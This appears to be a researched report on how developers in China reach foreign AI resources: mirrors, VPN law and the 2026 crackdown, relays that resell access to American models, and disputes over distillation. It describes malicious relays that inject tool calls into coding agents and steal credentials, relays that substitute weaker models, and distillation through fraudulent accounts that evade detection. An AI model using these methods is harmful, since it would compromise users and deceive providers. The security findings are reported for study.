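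The mirrors began to fail one after another on 6 June 2024, according to a Chinese developer's guide, *docker pull 超时Timeout失败的解决办法* (2024). SJTUG announced in *由监管要求下架 dockerhub 镜像* that it was closing its mirror immediately because of "regulatory requirements", following a notice from its superiors. The announcement does not name the agency or the rule. SJTUG told users that Docker's software would automatically fall back to the original site, but for many people in China the connection to that site timed out.

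Alibaba kept its mirror running, but from 2 July only users of its own cloud could use it, and only for a limited range of images, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Announcement on the adjustment of the image accelerator feature of Container Registry* (2024). The company advised customers to think carefully about relying on Docker Hub for live products.

American restrictions don't explain the closures. SJTUG closed a mirror that was open to everyone and attributed the decision to its own regulators. AppInChina notes that since August 2020 Docker's terms have barred organisations on the US Entity List, a list of foreign bodies subject to export restrictions, from its commercial services, but that rule applies only to the organisations named.

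The regulators' reasons remain unclear. AppInChina suggests that malicious images on Docker Hub may have added to official concerns. The regulators do not seem to have objected to Docker itself, since Tsinghua still mirrors the software needed to install it. TUNA's *Docker CE 软件仓库* warns that this mirror is not Docker Hub. Docker Hub differs in that anyone can upload an image to it, and an on-demand mirror will pass on whatever a user requests, possibly including VPN software, before its operator can check it.

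The official alternative, AtomHub, was much smaller. The OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source organisation, led its creation, and it had only some basic images when 素明诚 recommended it in *国内 Docker 配置 atomhub 镜像仓库*. Other mirrors have since appeared. *2026 年 5 月国内可用 Docker 镜像源列表与配置方法* (2026), a guide for developers, gives working addresses for images such as PyTorch's and advises against the old ones at NetEase and the University of Science and Technology of China. The closures thus pushed some users from well-known operators to obscure ones, which is a poor result if the aim was security.

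### Who answers for a mirror

Chinese authorities can hold the operator of a mirror in China responsible more easily than the operator of a foreign website. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to stop transmitting prohibited material when they find it on their services. The Interim Measures probably do not cover a mirror that only distributes files, because it generates no content. ModelScope also hosts applications that let visitors try models, which brings it closer to a public AI service.

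Some mirror operators try to limit their liability. Huawei Cloud's *开源镜像站 产品介绍* (2025), which describes its package mirror, has a chapter on "shared responsibility", the cloud industry's term for dividing duties between provider and customer. TUNA refuses to serve users in the European Union, citing laws and regulations that it does not name.

Officials have probably chosen to leave HF-Mirror alone rather than overlooked it, perhaps because it supplies files to developers without giving the public a place to chat with foreign models. The site openly advertises that it copies a platform China blocks, and the instructions for MindNLP, a library built for Huawei's state-backed MindSpore framework, use HF-Mirror's address. The Great Firewall could block that address as easily as any other.

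That is still much weaker than a policy of permitting mirrors. Docker Hub's mirrors operated for nine years before regulators closed them, and SJTUG gave its users no notice. Companies that rely on HF-Mirror could lose it in the same way.

### Building at home and publishing abroad

The Chinese government wants domestic platforms, but it also wants Chinese technology to spread abroad. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky et al., 2026) traces government support for open-source communities through the 14th Five-Year Plan (China's main economic plan for 2021 to 2025) and the 2025 "AI Plus" policy. At a conference in 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open-source development and international cooperation.

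Cities provide much of the practical support. Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, plans to offer data services, application testing and training through ModelScope, according to eHangzhou's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026). At a ModelScope conference, Nanjing announced closer cooperation with Alibaba, according to CCPIT Nanjing's *Nanjing Hosts AI Talent Summit 2026 and ModelScope Developer Conference* (2026). State-backed labs also use domestic tools. MERICS notes that Peng Cheng Lab, a research institute funded by the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments, built its open-source language model on MindSpore.

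Yet Chinese labs have published more on Hugging Face since China blocked it. Baidu released nothing there in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. zh-ai-community's *Chinese Open Source Heatmap* lists 381 releases by Qwen in the past year. ModelScope also has an account on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face gives these labs a worldwide audience. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million the following March. In August 2026, CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) put Qwen's downloads from Hugging Face that year at about 2.045 billion. Qwen's total across all platforms and years was just over 3 billion. Hugging Face therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of that total, or more if its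 downloads from earlier years are included, even though China blocks the site and Alibaba has its own platform. These figures don't measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly.

Labs also benefit from what outsiders do with their models. By August 2026, developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Jin and colleagues found that the best derivatives of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size. The original lab can study these improvements and use them in its next model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to further adoption. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access that could weaken this cycle.

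### Did the block protect Chinese platforms?

ModelScope gained users as the block on Hugging Face cut Chinese developers off from their main alternative, which is what we would expect if the block protected domestic platforms. Some individuals without a VPN probably had little choice but to use ModelScope. But the number of models on the platform grew late. It was still below 6,000 in July 2024, about ten months after the lasting block began, and then rose more than twelvefold over the next year.

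The growth in Chinese open-weight models better explains that jump. DeepSeek's R1 attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, and companies such as Baidu and MiniMax, which had favoured closed models, began to release their weights. ModelScope would have had far more models to host even if Hugging Face had stayed open. The block also protected ModelScope only partly. HF-Mirror offered the same files as Hugging Face, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers continued to use American open models extensively.

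Gitee is a rough comparison for ModelScope because China left GitHub mostly accessible. Gitee reached 10 million users, which suggests that a Chinese platform can attract a large audience without a permanent block on its foreign competitor. However, Gitee had government support, and GitHub's occasional outages may have encouraged some programmers to switch. The block on Hugging Face may have brought ModelScope some users sooner, but there is little sign that ModelScope needed it to survive.

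## VPNs, leased lines and overseas offices

A mirror can supply files, but logging in to Hugging Face, searching Google Scholar or making a video call to a foreign employer requires a connection to a server abroad. China began regulating such connections in 1996, before it built the Great Firewall, and police now use the 1996 rules against people who bypass the firewall.

### What the law forbids

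The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the basic rules for connecting to foreign networks in February 1996. *Provisional Regulation of the People's Republic of China* (Sabio, 2024) is an English text of the current version, revised in March 2024. Under Article 6, a network connecting directly to foreign networks must use the channels of the national public telecom network, and nobody may set up or use any other channel. Under Article 10, individuals and companies must connect through an approved access network, which for most people means their internet provider. The police can order violators to disconnect, warn them, fine them up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,000) and confiscate any illegal earnings.

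The 1997 version set the same maximum fine, according to DigiChina's *Provisional Computer Information Network International Interconnection Management Regulations* (1997). Chinese wages have risen many times over since then, so the fine is now a minor expense for a company, but confiscation has no upper limit.

It is debatable whether these rules cover an ordinary VPN. The implementing rules, published in English by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, define the channels as physical ones. A VPN's traffic leaves China through the state operators' own cables, so on a literal reading its user hasn't used another channel. The police read the rules more broadly. The implementing rules also set a lower maximum fine of 5,000 yuan for individuals who connect without using an access network.

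In January 2017, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice aimed at businesses that sell cross-border connections. The notice, which appears in CBL Translations' *China Internet Services Market Regulations*, forbids building or leasing international lines, including VPNs, for business without the telecom regulator's approval. Caixin Global's *Beijing Says Multinationals Need Not Fear VPN Crackdown* (2017) reports that the accompanying campaign was to run until March 2018 and outlawed dozens of popular VPN services. The notice doesn't mention private use, so the legal case against individual users is still based on the 1996 rules.

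People who sell VPN services without a license risk prison. CBL Translations warns that running an unlicensed service becomes a crime above certain thresholds, that managers are personally liable, and that prosecutors can charge firms supplying hosting or payments as joint offenders. It adds that Article 285 of the Criminal Law also covers tools "expressly designed to intrude into or control" computer systems. In 2017, a court in Guangxi, in southern China, sentenced Wu Xiangyang, who had run an unlicensed VPN business for several years, to five and a half years in prison.

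Draft data rules from 2021 would have punished more of the people who help others bypass the firewall. South China Morning Post's *China’s VPN providers face harsher punishment scaling Great Firewall* describes how the rules covered technical support, promotion, app downloads and payment services. Offenders could have been fined up to ten times what they had earned from such help.

The Ministry of Public Security went further on 31 January 2026, when it published a draft cybercrime law of 68 articles, as Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reports. Article 44 would ban giving others the tools to reach blocked information from abroad. Jamestown Foundation's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* calls this a blanket ban that shifts punishment from what people do online to the tools themselves, and finds no explicit exemption for commercial use. This could matter to an AI company,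 because an IT department that sets up VPN access for its engineers is helping others reach blocked sites. Licensed lines would presumably remain legal, but companies would have to infer this from the draft.

The public could comment on the draft cybercrime law until 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*. The bill had then been on the legislative agenda for five years. In mid-February, NPC Observer's legislation-tracking page, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China*, still listed it as not enacted.

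### What a company can lease

The lawful route for a company is a leased line, a private international connection rented from a licensed operator such as China Telecom. It usually joins an office in China to an office or server abroad. For example, when an engineer in Shanghai requests huggingface.co, the request might travel along the line and enter the public internet in Singapore, beyond the Chinese filters. The company therefore needs an endpoint abroad as well as the line.

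In 2017, MIIT spokesman Zhang Feng said that foreign-trade and multinational firms could use leased lines, and that companies and individuals who reached blocked sites legally would have no trouble (Yicai Global, *New VPN Regulation Will Not Affect Lawful Users, MIIT Says*). A Chinese AI start-up with no foreign customers or offices fits neither category of firm. The notice doesn't exclude it, but an operator may ask why it needs the line. The rules have no similar provision for a person working alone.

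A leased line is for internal use only. Operators must keep a record of each customer, and customers may not use a line to connect to data centres or platforms in order to run a telecom business. An AI company's engineers can presumably use the line to read papers and download model weights, but the company can't sell access to outsiders, so it can't use the line for a relay. Even without the rules on AI services, a public chatbot that sends its users' questions over the line to a foreign model would probably break the internal-use rule, because those users are outside the company.

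The company also gives up some privacy, because the authorities can see which sites people visit through state-approved VPNs (Batke and Edelson, 2026, *Behind the Great Firewall*). A lab may not much mind officials seeing that it downloads public models, but it might not want them to know which foreign coding tools its engineers use.

Operators usually quote a separate price for each line, depending on its bandwidth and distance. Bandwidth matters more to AI developers than to most office workers. A line of 10 megabits per second is enough for email and video calls, but downloading a 140-gigabyte model over it would take about 31 hours with nobody else using the line. At 100 megabits per second, the same download takes about three hours. A small firm that leases a line for its office work may therefore still need to download models from a mirror.

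### The programmer in Chengde

The best-known penalty for using a VPN fell on a programmer in Chengde, Hebei province, who had used one to reach foreign websites while working remotely for a foreign company. In 2023, the police treated his salary as illegal earnings and confiscated more than 1.05 million yuan, equal to three years' salary. The Guardian reported that he was also fined 200 yuan and that his employer was Turkish. Ai's *War on VPNs* calls the confiscated sum a fine, but it was about 70 times the maximum fine in the 1996 rules.

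Writing software for a Turkish company is legal. The offence was using the connection, but the penalty depended on what the programmer earned while using it. If penalties are calculated this way, a well-paid engineer who works for years through a VPN risks a far larger one than a student who uses a VPN to watch films, and a start-up that serves foreign customers through an unapproved connection might lose its revenue. Ai reported concern among people who work in internet services and foreign trade.

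Confiscations on this scale seem rare, though, given how many people use VPNs. ChinaFile's *IV. Evading the Locknet* cites surveys from 2015 and 2018 that put the share of internet users with circumvention tools at about 30 per cent, and one from 2022 that suggested 3 per cent. Even the lower figure would mean more than 30 million people.

Batke and Edelson tried to estimate how many people use VPNs from leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese surveillance company that monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang in 2022 and 2023. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4 per cent of the total, which they took as the upper limit for VPN traffic. On an average day, 48,000 internet addresses contacted Google. They roughly doubled this number to allow for missing data, which gave a minimum of 100,000 users, or 0.4 per cent of Xinjiang's population. They concluded that the true share was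 in the low single digits.

Batke and Edelson's minimum is less certain than it looks, because they also suspected that most of those attempts to reach Google had failed. Xinjiang is also a poor guide to VPN use among software developers elsewhere. The state has punished people there severely just for having WhatsApp on their phones, and Batke and Edelson assume that VPN use is higher in provinces such as Zhejiang and Guangdong, where engineers use VPNs to write and share code. Their estimate still undermines the common idea that anyone in China who wants a VPN has one. An experiment that gave students free VPNs also suggests that some people may not want one.

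### The crackdown of 2026

In April 2026, the authorities began targeting company lines as well as consumer VPNs. The evidence comes mostly from leaked notices and from sources who spoke to Radio Free Asia, whose report Chinascope summarises in *China Tightens Grip on Cross-Border Internet Access*. The industry ministry called in the three big state telecom operators, and officials began investigating cross-border lines and data-centre links that broke the rules. A technology company in Suzhou received a notice on 6 April saying that operators would cut such connections immediately. An engineer there said the authorities used to give companies a warning or time to fix the problem.

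A much broader notice in Shaanxi province banned all overseas traffic, including connections to Hong Kong, and said violators' IP addresses would be blocked without a refund. The mention of refunds suggests that the notice came from a hosting company and applied to rented servers rather than to every office in the province. That would still hurt AI developers, because the unattended machines that build software and download models are often rented.

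Chinascope's *Documents on China’s Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* describes the campaign as more coordinated than earlier ones. It also reached consumer services. According to HRIC, a human rights group, the well-known VPN LetsVPN announced that it was leaving mainland China. Tan (2026), in *China*, feared that the campaign would cut people off from foreign academic resources as well as news. Many users depend on what they call "airports", black-market services that sell access to servers abroad. When one closes, its customers have to find another seller they have no way to vet.

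### Universities

Universities have their own lawful international connections. The implementing rules recognise two non-profit networks, an education network under the education authorities and a science network under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and give them a discounted rate for international channels. A university group therefore doesn't need to lease a commercial line. But these networks don't guarantee access to every site a researcher wants, and many students use their own VPNs to reach the others.

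That became riskier in autumn 2026. *“使用即违法”* ("using it is illegal") (China Digital Times, 2026) lists dozens of warnings, inspections and equipment purchases by universities, hospitals and government offices since September. The list draws on posts by a single account on X. Many entries refer to official notices or tender documents, but others rely on anonymous submissions.

Several of the warnings cover the use of VPNs for research. On 9 October, the insurance school of the Central University of Finance and Economics told students not to install proxy tools even if they couldn't find the papers they needed. It warned that a record of VPN use could affect scholarships, graduate places and civil service applications. The next day, a school for intelligent technology at a Hangzhou institute of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences published an article whose title mentioned using VPNs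 to look up papers. The article said that using a foreign SIM card to reach restricted sites was also illegal. One user of Hugging Face's forum had finally reached the site that way.

An article that Guangxi Medical University shared describes a student who received 12 months' probation, recorded in the student's file, after repeatedly using a VPN and sending screenshots to a dormitory group chat. A vocational college in Yiwu paid 170,000 yuan for a system that logs cross-border browsing by account and recognises at least 200 "airports" (proxy services). A student in Zhejiang said that the university had called him or her in for visiting an English test's website and two foreign immigration sites, though the student hadn't used a VPN. If that account is accurate, some students may avoid even foreign sites that China doesn't block.

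In 2023, L-Squared thought university researchers could usually use VPNs legally. That may still be true for staff whose institution provides a VPN, but the recent warnings describe a student's use of their own VPN as an offence, whatever the purpose.

### Hainan's exception

Hainan, an island province that Beijing is turning into a free-trade port, has a pilot scheme called Global Connect. AsiaNews (2025), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that employees of companies registered and operating in the province can apply to a state-run data centre for direct access to the global internet without a VPN. Applicants need a 5G plan with one of the three state operators. The service is free and gives access to sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, according to Tropical Hainan's *Hainan’s Global Connect Pilot*.

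Accounts differ on how much of the internet the Hainan service opens. thenote.app's *China will drop the Great Firewall for some users* describes the access as unrestricted, while Tropical Hainan calls it limited. None of the three accounts mentions Hugging Face or Docker Hub. The service works through a mobile plan. It could help an engineer read papers and documentation, but it isn't designed for a server that downloads terabytes of data. A team in Beijing or Hangzhou would have to open a genuine business in Hainan before anyone could apply, and approval can take up to five months.

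### Offices and computing abroad

A company can avoid the firewall by doing some of its work outside China. The 1996 rules cover networks in the mainland, so an engineer in Singapore can use Hugging Face, Google Colab or YouTube. ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, has staff in Singapore and the United States as well as China. An overseas office can collect foreign datasets, test new tools and send useful material back to China over a leased line.

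Some companies train models abroad too. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on rented servers. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in South-East Asia. In both cases, the companies went abroad mainly to use American chips, which Washington restricts in China. Open access to foreign websites was a side benefit, so the cost of these projects is a poor measure of what the firewall alone costs Chinese labs.

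Training overseas can still have a large benefit, because servers in Malaysia can download foreign training data directly and only the finished model has to be sent to China. A trillion-parameter model can fit in about one terabyte, often far less than the raw material used to train it. Data collected in China has to be sent abroad to those servers, and China's data-export rules determine whether that is allowed.

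A foreign office doesn't exempt a Chinese company from every foreign restriction. Anthropic's ownership rule, for example, bars a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary from using Claude, even though no Chinese filter blocks its access.

Chinese authorities have also discouraged some researchers from going abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that the travellers might reveal secrets or be detained as bargaining chips. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Researchers who stay home can read published papers through a VPN, but they miss the conference conversations in which authors explain which experiments failed. Unlike most of the firewall's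 harms, this one affects the best researchers at the leading labs most.

### Why small teams pay more

| User | Usual route | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | Leased lines and foreign offices | High in total, low per engineer | Losing a line in a crackdown |
| University group | Education or science network | Low | Discipline for students who use their own VPN |
| Start-up | A small leased line or an unapproved VPN | High per engineer for a lawful line | Losing its only connection, or a penalty |
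| Individual | VPN or foreign SIM card | Low | A fine or confiscated earnings |

Most of the cost of a lawful route is fixed. Suppose a leased line, a server abroad and the staff time to manage them cost 20,000 yuan a month. That is 20 yuan per engineer for a lab with 1,000 engineers, but 4,000 for a start-up with five, a noticeable addition to every salary. The larger lab would need a faster line, but not one 200 times as expensive, because its engineers can share one copy of each download.

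A big lab also has alternatives if an operator cuts one of its lines, since its engineers can use another or ask colleagues in Singapore for the file. A five-person company may have nobody abroad and no lawyer to tell it whether its connection complies with the rules. In the Suzhou case, the authorities no longer allowed time to check compliance.

Most lawful routes are closed to individuals, whatever they can pay, but an unlawful VPN subscription may cost only a few dozen yuan a month. Most users probably never pay a fine, but they lose hours when a service stops working and worry about using it. The small risk of a penalty like the one in Chengde is most serious for freelancers, who have no employer to provide an approved line and may earn all their income from work done over the VPN.

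Small teams rarely train large models from scratch, so they need less from abroad, and a mirror may supply most of it. The burden is heaviest on start-ups that depend on foreign services a mirror can't copy, such as a closed model for writing code.

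## Resold access to American AI models

Mirrors can't supply closed models such as Claude and GPT, so programmers in China who want to use one have to send every request abroad. Many pay a relay service to do this.

### Why developers use relays

Chinese programmers want American models above all for writing code. In June 2026, American models held the top six places on a coding index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* (Qian, 2026) found that buyers of resold access include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists as well as AI researchers.

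Anthropic makes it hard for Chinese developers to buy directly. New users need a phone number from a supported country, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. The company has excluded Chinese-owned businesses abroad since September 2025, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. A relay's customers can skip all of this. They pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and don't need a VPN.

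China's own rules also prevent companies from acting as lawful local sales agents for Claude and GPT. In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (Meng, 2026), a China Newsweek article, the Shanghai criminal lawyer Shao Shiwei explains that a Chinese company can get a licence and sign agreements to resell Chinese models. Shao says Claude and GPT have no lawful agent in mainland China, however a reseller packages them. Qian adds that offering an AI service to the public without a filing is illegal, though most small relays go unpunished. So even if Anthropic lifted its ban, resellers would still need Chinese regulators to accept Claude.

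### How the resale works

A relay operator pools accounts with American AI companies and forwards customers' requests through them from a server abroad. The AI company sees the relay's address, not the customer's. If the company closes one account, the operator switches to another. Different businesses usually supply the accounts, run the relays and sell to the final customers, so the trade continues when one of them shuts down.

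Relays undercut the official price by 70 to 90 per cent, according to Qian, who found that they usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill. They can do this partly because a heavy user of a flat-rate subscription gets far more tokens than the same money would buy at the per-token price, so an operator can divide one subscription among several customers. Other operators rely on promotional credit or stolen credit cards. One operator told Meng that a relay whose costs are below a tenth of the official price is almost certainly using illicit sources.

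Some operators may also sell records of their customers' conversations. A relay can store every prompt and answer, and records of programmers solving real problems with Claude are good training data. Shao told Meng that some people buy such records from operators and sell them to model developers. Qian heard similar claims from Chinese developers but could not verify them. She found several collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face whose origin was unclear. A Chinese lab could therefore train on Claude's outputs without contacting Anthropic.

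### The size of the trade

The best count of relays comes from Team Cymru, an internet security company. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11 per cent of them, so it would be difficult to close the market by pressuring a few hosting companies.

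The figures count servers rather than businesses. One operator may run many servers, and some developers set up a relay only for themselves. But the scan could have missed a large part of the market. About 99 per cent of the relays in the first count ran one of two programs by the same developer. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a separate study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), identified 17 relays that academic researchers had used, and 11 of those ran mainly on a different family of software.

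Team Cymru also measured traffic to a cluster of 304 relays in the United States. In eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent these relays about 14 terabytes and received more than 7 terabytes back. Each address sent roughly 3.5 gigabytes on average, which is a lot for services that mostly handle text. Coding agents may account for much of this traffic. These programs use a model to carry out a programming task in many steps, and at each step they send the model the conversation and the relevant files again.

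Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded 1.4. Team Cymru said the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the messages, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. The 58-to-1 ratio of uploads to downloads fits ordinary coding at least as well. A lab collecting long answers to train on would probably download more.

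The trade is fairly open. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

### What buyers risk

A relay can change messages as well as read them. When a programmer uses a coding agent, the model's answer often contains a "tool call", an instruction that the agent carries out on the programmer's computer. A malicious relay can replace that instruction with one that installs malware or copies passwords. The programmer may notice the change if the agent asks for approval before each step, but an agent running on its own will carry out the new instruction without review.

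Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and colleagues tested 428 relays. Nine (about 2 per cent) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4 per cent) misused credentials that passed through them, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Two relays adapted their behaviour to evade detection, so the true shares may be higher. Meng reports that one relay took $500,000 in cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet, but a loss that large needs confirmation.

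Buyers may also get a weaker model than the one they paid for. Zhang and colleagues compared three popular relays with the official services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of the questions on a medical test correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through the relays. A faulty connection could explain some of that gap, so the researchers also used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 failed this check. In some cases, the answers matched a different model from the one the relay advertised. The researchers call this supporting evidence rather than proof, and they didn't test the other 14 relays.

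Substitution is a particular problem for universities. The 17 relays appear in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals, and most of the authors work in places such as China where the official services are restricted. A paper may report a result for GPT-5 that came from a cheaper model, and neither its authors nor its readers can check. Four of the relays had closed by the time the study appeared, so the experiments that used them are harder to repeat.

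### Beijing's response in 2026

The police acted against at least one operator before the government issued a public warning. In May 2026, a relay operator in Shanghai who called himself Guapi posted that he was closing. He wrote that police had detained him for 37 days for obtaining access to models illegally, that he was on bail and that he expected a conviction. He said he had given up his earnings and couldn't refund his customers. This is his own account, but Meng reports that it alarmed others in the trade and that some other operators shut down.

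Shao thinks prosecutors could treat bypassing a foreign company's account checks as breaking into a computer system, or as supplying tools for doing so. An operator with 10,000 users and monthly sales of 500,000 yuan could face three to seven years in prison. On this reading, the main legal risk comes from how an operator obtains access. One operator who shares a single account among many users told Meng that he considers this legal.

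The Ministry of State Security published its warning about relays, known in Chinese as "transfer stations", on 8 June. The notice, translated into English as *AI Transfer Stations*, acknowledges that relays "fill a market gap" and lists among their attractions that users can get round limits on network access and cross-border transmission. The ministry also warned that some relays pass off weak models as strong ones, sell users' data to model developers or hide programs that steal passwords. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms and protect their data, but did not ban relays. Relays still came under pressure afterwards. One operator told Meng that his supplier had begun to demand an internet licence from anyone who wanted to resell its access.

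There is little evidence of a wider police campaign. The only known report of police orders against relays in Hangzhou, from around August, comes from a partisan outlet. If there was such a campaign, it didn't end the trade. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean newspaper column, dates The Information's account of the Haidian building to 2 October. On 10 November, Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) described an active market in which cryptocurrency helps with payment. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such uses.

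Qian wrote in the spring that the Chinese government wasn't especially motivated to stop developers from using American models. Later events mostly support that view. Officials warned about fraud and leaks, and police detained a relay operator over how he got his access, but the authorities took no visible step to cut off relays as a whole. They cracked down much harder on VPNs in the same months, perhaps because a relay gives users access to a coding assistant rather than the whole foreign internet.

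### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July. The events of the previous weeks suggest that the ban arose from a dispute between two companies rather than from government policy.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known attempt to extract Claude's capabilities, in a letter seen by Reuters (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). At the end of the month, developers found hidden code in Claude Code that checked a user's time zone and proxy settings and added subtle markers to prompts sent to Anthropic (AsiaOne, *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*, 2026). The markers could help identify users in China or at Chinese labs. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic replied that the company had launched this as an experiment in March to stop unauthorised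 resellers and distillation. He said it had since introduced stronger measures and had been planning to remove the code (*Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code*, 2026).

In an internal notice on 2 July, Alibaba said that Claude Code had "back-door risks" and that it had put the tool on a list of high-risk software, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026). Alibaba told staff to use Qoder, its own coding tool. It also told them to remove Claude models from company computers, according to *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* (Hsiao, 2026).

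None of these accounts mentions an order from the state. Anthropic's hidden code gave Alibaba a good security reason for the ban, since few companies would let an outside supplier secretly tag their engineers' work. Alibaba also had commercial reasons. The ban gave Qoder more users, and if Alibaba's staff had kept using Claude, Anthropic might have gained more evidence for its accusation. The government may have applied pressure privately, but the events can be explained without it. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the notice, though Reuters confirmed the ban through its own source.

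The ban also suggests that Alibaba's engineers had been using Claude Code at work, about ten months after Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned companies.

### The distillation claims

AI companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about Chinese labs distilling American models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026), the letter about Alibaba alleged nearly twice as many exchanges from nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

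| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the lab wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Advanced capabilities for Qwen |

Anthropic says the first three labs reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes distillation hard to spot. If Alibaba's alleged exchanges were spread evenly across accounts and days, each account would have made about 26 a day, no more than a busy programmer might.

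According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own model to steer away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to help it meet Chinese censorship requirements.

OpenAI made a similar complaint in February. It told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the legal-analysis site Just Security.

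In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US government advisory, added StepFun and Z.ai to the list of labs. It alleges that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. It also calls distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and says their government was probably aware of it.

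Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. Those two American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The advisory is also imprecise about volumes. For example, it says Z.ai distilled billions of tokens of data from GPT-5.5, which is too vague to check whether the word "core" is accurate.

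### How much distillation explains

China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry's spokesperson addressed the substance more directly, saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This response defends the technique but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

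Technical critics question whether the volumes are large enough to matter. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls DeepSeek's reported use of Claude "quite small" and the likely effect of the three campaigns very mixed. It also notes that nobody outside the labs knows how much use Anthropic failed to detect, or how much the labs took from other American models.

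If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's exchanges would total roughly 300 million tokens, MiniMax's 26 billion and Alibaba's 58 billion. Pre-training a large model takes trillions of tokens, so even Alibaba's total would add little. But labs use distilled data mainly after pre-training, when a much smaller set of good examples can change how a model behaves. The objection about volume is therefore strong for DeepSeek but much weaker for MiniMax and Alibaba.

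*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a technical essay, makes a different objection, arguing that the biggest gains now come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code that must pass a test, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Because the model learns from its own attempts, examples distilled from Claude help mostly at the start, when the model may not solve any problems and so has no success to learn from. On this view, losing access to Western models would do little harm to the main source of Chinese progress.

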